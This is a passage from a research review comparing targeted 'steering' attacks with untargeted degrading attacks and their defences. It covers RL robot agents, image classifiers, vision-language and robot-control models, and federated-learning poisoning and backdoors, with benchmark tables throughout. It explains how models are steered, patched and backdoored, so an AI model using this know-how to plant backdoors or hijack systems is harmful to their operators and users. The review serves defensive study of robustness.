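| None | 4,545 | 972 | 3,234 |
| ATLA | 4,543 | 979 | 2,860 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,082 | 847 | 2,501 |
| RAD | 4,312 | 761 | 2,349 |
| WocaR | 3,467 | 831 | 1,687 |
| SA-PPO | 3,510 | 575 | 765 |
| TDRT | 4,244 | 674 | 1,500 |

The strongest attacks earned little more than noise did against SA-PPO, but nearly three times as much as noise against ATLA. TDRT falls between the two because it failed on closing the drawer and pressing the handle. On the other eight tasks, the strongest attacks averaged 759 against TDRT and 720 against SA-PPO.

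SA-PPO cut average clean performance by 23%, compared with 7% for TDRT. For example, no attack could make the SA-PPO arm close the drawer it had learned to open, but the arm scored only 2,156 on its own task, less than half of the undefended arm's 4,714. The TDRT arm scored 4,237 on the same task, but attackers could make it close the drawer almost perfectly.

Closing a drawer is also easy to do by accident. Random noise alone made the undefended arm do it in 22% of episodes, so a small change in a capable arm's behaviour may be enough to close the drawer. The SA-PPO arm may have resisted the attack partly because it had become less able to move the drawer in either direction. But low clean performance doesn't fully explain the defences' success, because on closing the window, SA-PPO and TDRT both kept about 97% of the undefended arm's clean performance and still reduced the attack reward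 to the level of noise.

### Why smoothing carries over

SA-PPO was designed only to counter attacks that reduce reward, but its penalty doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. It limits the range of actions an attacker can make the agent take, whether the attacker wants the agent to close a window or just to fail to open it.

WocaR's results fit this explanation. It smooths the agent mainly in states where a mistake would greatly reduce reward, and its average attack reward falls between those of adversarial training and SA-PPO. A steering attacker can use the states that WocaR smooths less. For example, an arm's choice of direction might make little difference to its own reward but bring the arm within reach of the attacker's object.

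Adversarial training prepares an agent for the attacks it meets in training. In ATLA, the simulated attacker's reward depends only on how much reward the agent loses, not on what the agent does instead. If an arm is supposed to open a window, the attacker can do well by making it wave about, so nothing in the training pushes the attacker to learn the harder trick of making the arm close the window. The agent then gets little practice at resisting that trick. Yamabe and colleagues give a similar explanation, citing earlier work in which adversarially trained agents remained vulnerable to attacks they hadn't been trained against.

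The window test is especially informative because the retrained ATLA attacker used the same method as in ATLA's own training and differed only in its goal. It still earned 4,270 from an ATLA-trained arm. PA-ATLA's results were more mixed. The retrained PA-AD attacker earned 3,978 from a PA-ATLA arm on closing the window, but only 232 on pulling the handle, compared with 2,065 from an undefended arm.

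### Did the attacks leave the victim's reward intact?

The usual argument for treating steering separately is that an attacker can control an agent without reducing its reward, as in the earlier example of a vehicle sent past a shop. The robot-arm experiment doesn't test this, because an arm steered into closing a window fails at its own task of opening it. An agent that kept a high reward under every permitted attack would therefore have resisted this kind of steering too.

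ATLA's failure on the window therefore shows that the agent had learned to resist some ways of losing reward but not others. In principle, a designer could fix this by using a more varied set of simulated attackers that all try to reduce the agent's reward. That wouldn't help against an attacker who can achieve their goal without reducing the agent's reward.

Yamabe and colleagues ran a separate set of tests in which the attacks raised the victim's reward. They imagine a designer who deliberately limits how fast a car drives, and an attacker who makes it drive faster. For the tests, they stopped training several simulated agents at a moderate level of performance, and the attacks then increased the reward those agents earned. An operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

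Some of the agents were walking robots, and others had to find their way through a maze. The table shows each agent's reward without an attack and under the most successful attack.

| Agent | No defence | TDRT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,027 → 4,681 | 2,944 → 3,425 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,178 → 4,023 | 1,970 → 2,606 |
| Hopper | 1,405 → 3,198 | 1,310 → 2,190 |
| Maze, 8 × 8 | 0.44 → 0.94 | 0.39 → 0.65 |
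| Maze, 16 × 16 | 0.46 → 0.96 | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| Maze, 8 × 8, seen as images | 0.37 → 0.92 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Maze, 16 × 16, seen as images | 0.38 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.63 |

TDRT reduced the attackers' gain by about half on Hopper and the smaller maze without images, and by more on everything else. This result is the best evidence that smoothing protects against steering that doesn't hurt the victim's reward. In the image mazes, where the budget was 3/255, only the white-box attack was very successful, even with no defence. The other attacks couldn't learn to manipulate so many pixels.

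Yamabe and colleagues tried no other defence in these tests. ATLA, PA-ATLA, RAD and WocaR all try to protect reward, so an attack that raises reward would be the clearest test of whether that is the wrong way to defend against steering. The argument that they would fail is so far only theoretical.

### Testing the smoothed agents for lost reward

In Yamabe and colleagues' reward-minimisation tests, whose scores appear in the previous section, the most damaging attacks cut an undefended agent's reward by 74% to 96%, an SA-PPO agent's by 5% to 51%, and a TDRT agent's by 17% to 58%. Under both defences, the largest loss was on Hopper.

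Smoothing therefore helps against both kinds of attacker, but it doesn't make an agent safe from either. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, an attack that only tries to lower reward still reduced the overall reward of agents protected by smoothing and of agents trained by solving a game between attacker and defender.

The reward-minimisation tests included no adversarial-training defence, and the robot-arm tests included no reward-minimising attack, so no ATLA agent in the study faced both kinds of attacker. ATLA's published results against reward-minimising attacks come from other agents on other tasks. We can't tell whether the arms that were easy to steer would have resisted the attack they had trained for.

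### What else could explain the pattern?

The ATLA agents may have been poor examples of adversarial training. Yamabe and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings for each defence and kept the agent with the highest clean performance. Robust training often lowers clean performance somewhat, so this rule may favour agents on which the training had little effect. ATLA's average clean performance was almost identical to that of the undefended agents, which is consistent with this explanation. The problem was less likely to affect SA-PPO and TDRT because the strength of their smoothing penalty was fixed in the main tests.

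Yamabe and colleagues also gave the arms a simpler network, without memory, for every defence. This makes the comparison more even but leaves out part of what made ATLA effective, because its strongest version combined memory with a smoothing penalty. They describe no smoothing penalty in their version of ATLA. Their RAD results need similar caution, because RAD's code isn't public and they had to write their own.

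Luck in training could also affect individual results. The paper reports how scores vary between episodes, but not between agents trained separately by the same method, so ATLA's success on pulling the handle, or TDRT's failure on pressing it, might not recur in a new training run. Luck is much less likely to explain the advantage of smoothing, which appears across most of the ten tasks.

Another possibility is that the attacks on smoothed agents were too weak. BIA earned 21 against the SA-PPO arm that had learned to open the window, while random noise earned 478. A trained attack should do at least as well as noise, so BIA's training had evidently gone wrong. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA may fail to learn when the victim hardly ever behaves like the recordings. The reward-based attacks, which had a clearer signal to learn from, earned 485, slightly more than noise.

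Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the attack used to test it. When the attacker wanted the TDRT arm to press the handle, PA-AD scored 1,215 and the better version of BIA scored 1,928. On those results alone, the defence would have looked fairly successful, but the retrained ATLA attacker scored 4,067. A new attack might expose similar weaknesses in SA-PPO. The RAT attack would have been worth including because it made an arm open a tap in 84% of attempts, compared with 12% for the best attack here, although the two experiments used different victims and perhaps different budgets.

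### Training against an attacker who steers

RAT-ATLA changes ATLA's simulated attacker so that it tries to steer the agent rather than degrade its performance. This should help if adversarial training fails because the simulated attacker has the wrong goal, but the gains in the previous section's table are modest, and RAT-ATLA did slightly worse than ATLA on opening a tap.

RAT-WocaR did far better than RAT-ATLA on the two tap tasks but slightly worse on the two door tasks. It presumably uses WocaR's smoothing penalty, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison didn't include ordinary WocaR, so we can't separate the effect of smoothing from that of knowing the attacker's goal.

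An older experiment measured steering directly, which the RAT comparison did not. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker to drive a simulated robot to a place the attacker chose. The attacker altered the robot's actions instead of its observations. Whenever the robot reached its own goal or the attacker's, both goals moved to new random positions.

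Without any defence, the attacked robot reached the attacker's goal an average of 10.8 times per episode and its own goal once. After adversarial training against the same attacker, it reached the attacker's goal 6.0 times and its own 5.7 times. The training also reduced the number of goals it reached when not under attack from 11.5 per episode to 9.4. Because the goals kept moving, the robot was learning to resist being steered towards many targets, which is closer to the problem a designer faces than resisting a single target.

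However, the method worked only when Lee and colleagues started with a robot that already knew its task, and even then the result depended heavily on the random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training. Robots that trained from scratch under attack learned almost nothing. The researchers suspect that the attacker was too strong for these robots to succeed often enough to learn.

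Smoothing might not have worked in its place. An attacker who alters actions doesn't need the agent to misread anything, so a steady response to false observations offers no direct protection. Lee and colleagues found that the robots hardest to steer were those that often pushed their controls to the limit, which they contrast with earlier findings that smooth policies resist false observations. But a real machine that constantly switches between extremes would wear out faster.

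### Evidence from safety-constrained robots

No one seems to have independently replicated Yamabe and colleagues' experiment. Researchers still commonly test new defences only for lost reward. Venkatesh and colleagues, for example, evaluated their 2026 defence by the agent's return with and without an attacker, so their results don't show whether an attacker could choose what the agent does.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest independent check in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They studied controllers that learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Their attacker tries to raise the safety cost, regardless of the effect on reward. They note that earlier attacks on such controllers caused safety violations without reducing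 task reward, so an operator who monitored only performance could miss them.

The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and no access to the controller's internals. The attacker uses these episodes, and practice in a similar environment, to learn which states a safe controller tends to avoid, and then chooses false observations that should lead the real controller into those states. Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated tasks with cars and drones and on one driving map, with three budgets for each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, it raised the safety cost more than any other attack with the same access. They also tried it on a physical mobile robot.

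Attacks on six hardened versions of the controllers followed the same pattern as the robot-arm experiment. Smoothing reduced the safety cost under attack, but adversarial training protected the controllers inconsistently. Tampering with the recordings to mislead the attacker was also unreliable.

This agreement is valuable because the research group, tasks and attack were all different, but the attacker's aim was different too. Raising a known safety cost is a less specific aim than making a robot follow a chosen policy. Because the designer has already written down the safety cost, they can simulate an attacker who wants to raise it, an advantage the designers of the robot arms didn't have.

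## What do experiments on image models show?

Training an image classifier on untargeted attacks makes it harder to fool than training it on attacks with random targets. The experiments are less informative about steering, because most count how often a defended model makes any error rather than how often an attacker gets the exact output they wanted.

### Using targets to find any error

Researchers run targeted attacks on image models to test whether an attacker could steer them and to search for errors of any kind.

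AutoAttack, the search for errors that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combines four attacks that need no tuning. It counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- an untargeted version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size
- the same search aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with a different loss function
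- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine wrong labels
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs

The nine labels are the wrong labels that the classifier scores highest. They include every wrong label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, but leave out 990 wrong labels in ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand labels.

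Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of two of these searches on classifiers that other researchers had defended. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a better search gives a lower figure. On photographs, robust accuracy was lower under the targeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons for the gradient search and 29 of 32 for FAB. In the most extreme case, switching to the targeted version lowered it from 48.4% to 35.9%. On handwritten digits, the untargeted versions usually did better. The comparison slightly favours the targeted searches because they tried nine labels, while the untargeted ones got five random starting points.

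The loss functions suggest why targets help. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct label, $z_t$ the score of the target, and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th highest score of all. The attacker tries to raise one of these:

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad -\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The untargeted search pushes the image toward whichever wrong label is closest at the moment, but the attacker may be unable to reach that label. Suppose "dog" scores 1.0 below "cat" and "truck" scores 1.5 below it, and the attacker can gain at most 0.8 on "cat" with "dog" but up to 2.0 with "truck". An untargeted search will probably move toward "dog" and get stuck 0.2 short, while a search aimed at "truck" ends up 0.5 ahead of "cat".

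The denominators deal with a separate problem, which is that the usual loss has almost no gradient when the classifier is extremely confident, and the computer may round what is left to zero. On one defended CIFAR-10 classifier, an untargeted search with the usual loss reduced accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%. With the new loss, an untargeted search reduced it to 44.5% and a targeted one to 41.2%. Most of the improvement in the attack on this classifier therefore came from the loss function, not from the targets.

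Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 classifiers had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still a common reference point. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an example of the advanced attacks that many earlier defences failed to withstand. Two of its four attacks are targeted, but its score counts every error alike, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get one particular label.

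### Which kind of attack is stronger?

Researchers disagree about whether targeted attacks are stronger than untargeted ones. According to *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021), Carlini and Wagner, who designed a widely used attack, held that targeted attacks are stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker. Lindqvist tested both kinds on small undefended classifiers, choosing each target at random, and agreed with Kurakin and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 84.3% without an attack.

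| Attack | Random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 46.4% | 17.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high-confidence version | 85.7% | 7.9% |

The last two rows are poor evidence. The targeted high-confidence attack left the classifier more accurate than it was with no attack, so the search had evidently gone wrong. The first two rows are more believable, but they show only whether the classifier was right. If the attacker pushed an image to a wrong label other than the target, it counts as an error even though the attacker failed to steer the classifier.

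Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the target label is chosen. Suppose an attacker with a perfect search can make a classifier assign an ImageNet photograph only three of the 999 wrong labels. An untargeted attack always succeeds, and so does a targeted attack that tries every wrong label and keeps the easiest. An attack with a random target succeeds 0.3% of the time. An attack aimed at the hardest label never succeeds, and the label the classifier considers least likely will often be nearly as hard. AutoAttack tries the most likely wrong labels and counts a success on any of them, so it comes close to the easiest-label case.

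A "stronger" attack can mean one that gives the attacker more control or one that does more damage. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, call an attack stronger if it can produce a chosen label, because that takes more control than causing just any error.

### Training on random targets

A designer who uses adversarial training has to decide what the simulated attacker should aim for. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) compared these options on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using standard adversarial training, a variant called TRADES, and a new method, DBAT. TRADES adds a penalty that pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images. DBAT gives attacked images their own labels during training, such as "attacked cat", and merges these with the ordinary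 labels afterwards. The last column shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Simulated attacker's target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| Standard | Random label | About 88% | 45.9% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| TRADES | Random label | About 86% | 52.3% |
| DBAT | None | 92.2% | 44.1% |
| DBAT | Random label | 95.0% | 40.1% |
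| DBAT | Least likely label | 95.7% | 34.4% |

Random targets lowered robust accuracy by 5.58 percentage points for standard adversarial training and by 0.76 points for TRADES. With DBAT, targeting the least likely label reduced robust accuracy more than targeting a random one. All three methods gained some clean accuracy.

A plausible reason is that a simulated attacker with a random target usually aims for labels that a real attacker would avoid. With ten labels, a random target is the easiest wrong label only one time in nine. The training images are therefore less challenging, and the classifier trains less on the mistakes it is most likely to make. TRADES may have lost less because its penalty discourages the output from changing in any direction, much as policy smoothing does for an agent, but a comparison of two methods can't confirm this.

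Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also found that untargeted adversarial training gave better robustness than targeted training. They used targeted attacks to test classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Untargeted training therefore seems to help even when the attacker has a target, as one would expect if preventing all errors also prevents the ones the attacker wants.

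Levi and Kontorovich's results can't settle that point, because AutoAttack counts any error as a success. A classifier trained on random targets might be easier to fool overall but harder to push to a distant label. Zhang and Evans's cost-sensitive training, described earlier, protected chosen pairs of labels better than general training, so a designer who is worried about only a few kinds of mistakes may still have reason to train against those specifically.

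### The collapse of adversarial logit pairing

In 2018, a defence called adversarial logit pairing appeared to make a large advance on ImageNet, but only against targeted attacks. Logits are the scores that a classifier gives to each label before it turns them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, took ordinary adversarial training and added the penalty

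$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $z(x_i)$ is the list of scores for an image, $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked version of that image, and $m$ is the number of images in the batch. The penalty teaches the classifier to give both versions similar scores for every label, and not just the same answer.

Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks in training and testing on ImageNet. They argued that an untargeted attack can succeed by making the classifier confuse two very similar dog breeds, which isn't a meaningful failure. The attacks aimed for a random label or the least likely one, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 and taking at most ten steps. Under the worst of these attacks, the classifier labelled 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

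Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues attacked the model that Kannan and colleagues had released, with the same budget but up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model assigned the attacker's randomly chosen label to 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they hadn't released.

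The defence failed against the kind of attack it was supposed to stop, so the switch from targeted to untargeted attacks doesn't explain the collapse. The original search for a successful attack had ended too soon. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss surface around individual images and found that the defence sometimes made it bumpier. An attacker then needed more steps but still reached the target.

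They also objected to the use of targeted attacks, because a defence that works only against targeted attacks is weaker than one that works against untargeted ones. Even if the 27.9% figure had been correct, it would not have shown how well the classifier performs against an attacker who accepts any error.

Mosbach and colleagues then tested another released model and several of their own on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. The short search took 10 steps from one starting point, and the long search took 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points.

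| Training | No attack | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit pairing, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training, least likely target | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training plus logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released model looks like the best of the four on the short search but does far worse than plain adversarial training on the long one. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. Logit pairing helped more on CIFAR-10, raising robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% when half of the training images were attacked. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether gains like this were real or the distorted loss surface still kept their search from finding some errors.

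### Attacks built on a different model

Attacks built on a substitute model usually cause errors in the target model far more often than they produce the attacker's chosen label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built seven kinds of attack on one undefended classifier and tried them on three other undefended classifiers. The table gives the average success rates of the least and most successful attacks in each test.

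| Attacker's goal | Budget | Least successful | Most successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any error | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Chosen label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen label | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

With a chosen label and the smaller budget, six of the seven attacks had an average success rate of 0.0% on other classifiers. One of them, projected gradient descent, produced the chosen label 99.4% of the time on the classifier it was built for. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that many untargeted attacks succeed at the larger budget because they damage the image in a general way that would confuse almost any classifier. Such damage doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular label.

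None of these classifiers had a defence, so a designer who tested a new defence only with targeted attacks from a substitute model, at a budget of 4/255, would see the attacks succeed at a rate near zero even if the defence did nothing.

For adversarially trained classifiers, the same researchers report only untargeted results. Attacks built on one such classifier caused errors in another 5.8% of the time with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 37.2% of the time with 16/255. Even an attacker with full access succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time at the smaller budget, which makes the 5.8% rate less reassuring. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers separately and found a similar overlap, with more than 80% of the test images fooling either all four or none. It remains unclear whether an attacker could make a chosen label transfer from one adversarially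 trained classifier to another.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues directly compared steering and degrading attacks against purification, which cleans an image before the classifier receives it. They placed eight purifiers, one at a time, in front of the same undefended classifier. With a budget of 16/255, attackers who ignored the purifier rarely steered the classifier, getting their chosen label for an average of 2.4% of images. Attackers who built the attack through a ninth purifier, a fast one based on a diffusion model, got their chosen label for 81% of images. When these attackers accepted any wrong label, they succeeded on every image.

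Steering was therefore somewhat harder than degrading, but purification prevented neither. The attackers knew the classifier behind the purifier and had to guess only the purifier, which gave them an important advantage.

### Models that describe images

Vision-language models take an image and some text, such as a question, and write an answer. Many of them use CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions, to turn the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A language model then uses the embedding and the text to write the answer, so an attacker who can change the embedding may be able to change the answer.

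*Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces a defence called FARE, which retrains only the image encoder. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ the one in training, FARE looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|^2\right].$$

In FARE, the simulated attacker moves an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position, and training pulls it back. The formula uses neither a correct label nor a target. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder so that attacked images still match the names of their classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a way to avoid TeCoA's tendency to overfit, and proposes another method that guides training with better text.

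FARE is one of the few defences for image models that researchers have tested against both kinds of attack. *Robust CLIP* reports attacks on LLaVA, a vision-language model, that aimed either to make its answers worse or to make it produce a false caption of the attacker's choice. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA resisted the attack and still gave high-quality answers. This fits the pattern from control agents, where smoothing the agent's responses helped against both goals.

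How well a robust image encoder protects a model depends on how much the attacker can change the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder and with three robust ones, asking it questions about images and counting its wrong answers. The attackers had full access to the model and tried to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

| Image encoder | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
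|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| FARE | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| TeCoA | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| SimCLIP | 12.8% | 33.2% |

At the larger budget, the robust encoders gave almost no benefit. The attack may not have been very strong, since it failed on about 60% of questions even with the undefended encoder. A better attack might show clearer differences between the encoders. The robust encoders also shared weaknesses. At 4/255, an attack built on FARE succeeded 11.6% of the time against SimCLIP, nearly as often as an attack built on SimCLIP itself.

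### Models that control robots

Vision-language-action models turn a camera image and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Attackers usually target them with a patch, a printed pattern placed in the camera's view. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount but leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a targeted patch attack called DURA. In one test, a real robot arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers held the printed patch in view, the arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they brought it back.

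The main experiments used OpenVLA, a publicly available model, on simulated tasks. With full access to the model, DURA had a success rate of 100%. Without access, it reached 86.0% with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. But these figures include every failed task, whether or not the robot did what the attacker wanted. The robot failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch, so part of any such success rate is unrelated to steering. *Hidden in Plain Sight* therefore adds a measure called attack precision, which separates failures caused by the attacker's chosen action from accidental ones, and DURA scored highly on it.

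In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed an untargeted patch that pushes the model's internal representation of the scene away from the normal one and weakens the match between the image and the instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or which robot it controls, and doesn't choose what the robot does instead.

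Xu and colleagues' defence closely resembles FARE. They retrain the image encoder so that it represents a scene similarly with and without the attacker's changes. The training uses no target, so it could plausibly protect a robot from steering as well, provided the encoder's representations also stay stable under patches it wasn't trained on. They published the defence ten months before DURA appeared, so their tests could not include DURA.

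## How does the comparison change when the attacker corrupts the training data?

A defence against corrupted training data can keep a model accurate overall but still let the attacker steer it. Some defences work against both kinds of attack, but a defence's original purpose doesn't reliably show whether it is one of them. In one large benchmark, Krum, a rule designed to protect accuracy, was more effective against backdoors than against attacks on accuracy.

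### Three goals, and what an accuracy check can reveal

A poisoner may want to lower overall accuracy, change the answer on a chosen example, or plant a backdoor. The attack budget for poisoning is usually the share of the training data the attacker controls.

To plant a simple backdoor, an attacker pastes a small pattern onto some training images and gives them all the same label, such as "truck". In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the images and leaves their correct labels in place, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

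Changing the answer on one example $x_t$ to a chosen label $y_p$ takes more planning, because the attacker can't alter $x_t$ itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{D_p}\; \ell\big((x_t, y_p);\, w_*\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \ell(D_{\text{tr}};\, w).$$

Here $D_p$ is the poisoned data, $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the whole training set including $D_p$, and $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $w$. The attacker has to predict how the poisoned images will change the trained parameters $w_*$, and then how that change will affect the model's answer on $x_t$.

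An operator with trusted test data can detect poisoning meant to degrade the model by measuring accuracy, since that attack succeeds only if accuracy falls. Measuring accuracy is nearly useless against poisoning that targets a single input or plants a backdoor. In a test set of 10,000 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and a backdoor need not change accuracy at all if no test image contains its trigger.

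### Filtering, voting and reconstructing the trigger

A designer who controls training can look for unusual examples and remove them. Spectral Signatures, an early filter, takes all the training images with one label and finds the direction in which the network's internal representations of them vary most. The designer then discards the images whose representations lie furthest along that direction. This works only if the poisoned images are a minority and their representations differ from those of the clean images, and the few that escape the filter may be enough to preserve a backdoor.

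A designer can use certified voting without guessing what poisoned data looks like. The designer splits the training set into, say, 100 groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group by its content alone, so an added example affects only one group and changes at most one vote. Suppose 60 models vote "cat", 25 "dog" and 3 "truck". An attacker who adds 17 examples can at most narrow the vote to 43 to 42, so "cat" still wins. The attacker would need to add at least 29 examples to make "truck" win. As with attacks on a finished classifier, the guarantee against any error also covers steering.

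Voting's guarantee covers only a small number of changed images. An attacker with 1% of a 50,000-image training set controls 500 images, and no vote among 100 models is guaranteed to withstand that many changes. Splitting the set among 1,000 models would leave each with only 50 images to learn from.

Trigger reconstruction takes place after training. In Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, the designer searches, for each label $t$, for the smallest pattern that turns any image into a $t$:

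$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big)\Big] + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels the pattern $p$ covers, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term keeps the mask small. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the designer suspects a backdoor and can retrain the model to ignore the pattern. The search covers every label, so the designer doesn't need to know the attacker's label, but must assume that the trigger is small and works on most images.

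Other methods try to remove a backdoor without reconstructing it. One is to train the model further on clean data. Another, for language models, is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activity.

### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, jointly train a model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A malicious client can poison its own data or send back false changes.

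One client can move a plain average as far as it likes. If four clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for some parameter and a fifth sends −50, the average is −9.2 but the median is still 1.0. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is harder to move:

- **Median and trimmed mean** treat each parameter separately. The first takes the middle value, and the second discards the extremes before averaging.
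- **Krum** uses the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. With $n$ clients, of whom $f$ may be malicious, it picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several such updates.
- **DnC** finds the main direction in which the updates differ and drops those furthest along it.
- **FLTrust** compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. An update counts for more the closer its direction is to the server's, and for nothing if it points the opposite way.

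All of these defences except FLTrust need a majority of clients to be honest. Most also assume that honest clients hold similar data, because otherwise an honest client with unusual data looks like an attacker.

Backdoor defences use similar tools. Norm clipping limits the length of each update. CRFL clips the model's parameters and adds noise to them, which gives a certified guarantee against sufficiently small attacks. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips the updates in it and adds noise.

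### The same defences against both kinds of attack

In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against eight untargeted attacks and seven targeted ones, most of them backdoors. They used two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, two training algorithms, and clients with either similar or differing data, for 2,040 combinations in all. The table gives averages over attacks and settings, with MNIST first and CIFAR-10 second. The last three defences are designed for backdoors.

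| Defence | Accuracy, untargeted attacks | Accuracy, targeted attacks | Success rate, targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% / 57.2% | 89.6% / 64.2% | 76.7% / 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% / 68.8% | 90.1% / 73.7% | 42.4% / 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% / 61.8% | 89.0% / 69.8% | 69.2% / 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% / 60.2% | 88.4% / 61.8% | 29.1% / 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% / 64.6% | 92.7% / 68.0% | 32.5% / 8.6% |
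| DnC | 83.3% / 69.8% | 86.9% / 69.5% | 53.2% / 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% / 72.0% | 94.2% / 71.3% | 18.8% / 46.3% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% / 65.4% | 91.5% / 70.8% | 75.6% / 54.5% |
| CRFL | 68.9% / 51.4% | 88.3% / 53.9% | 76.0% / 63.4% |
| FLAME | 76.6% / 67.4% | 95.3% / 67.8% | 22.2% / 17.9% |

FLTrust protected accuracy best on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 targeted attacks still succeeded 46.3% of the time. Choosing it for its accuracy alone would have left the model open to steering. Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than a plain average against untargeted attacks on MNIST, yet they cut the success of targeted attacks by more than half on MNIST and by more than four-fifths on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping, a backdoor defence, helped more with accuracy than with backdoors. CRFL hardly helped against backdoors, presumably because these attacks were larger than its guarantee covers. FLAME was the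 only one of the ten defences that did fairly well throughout.

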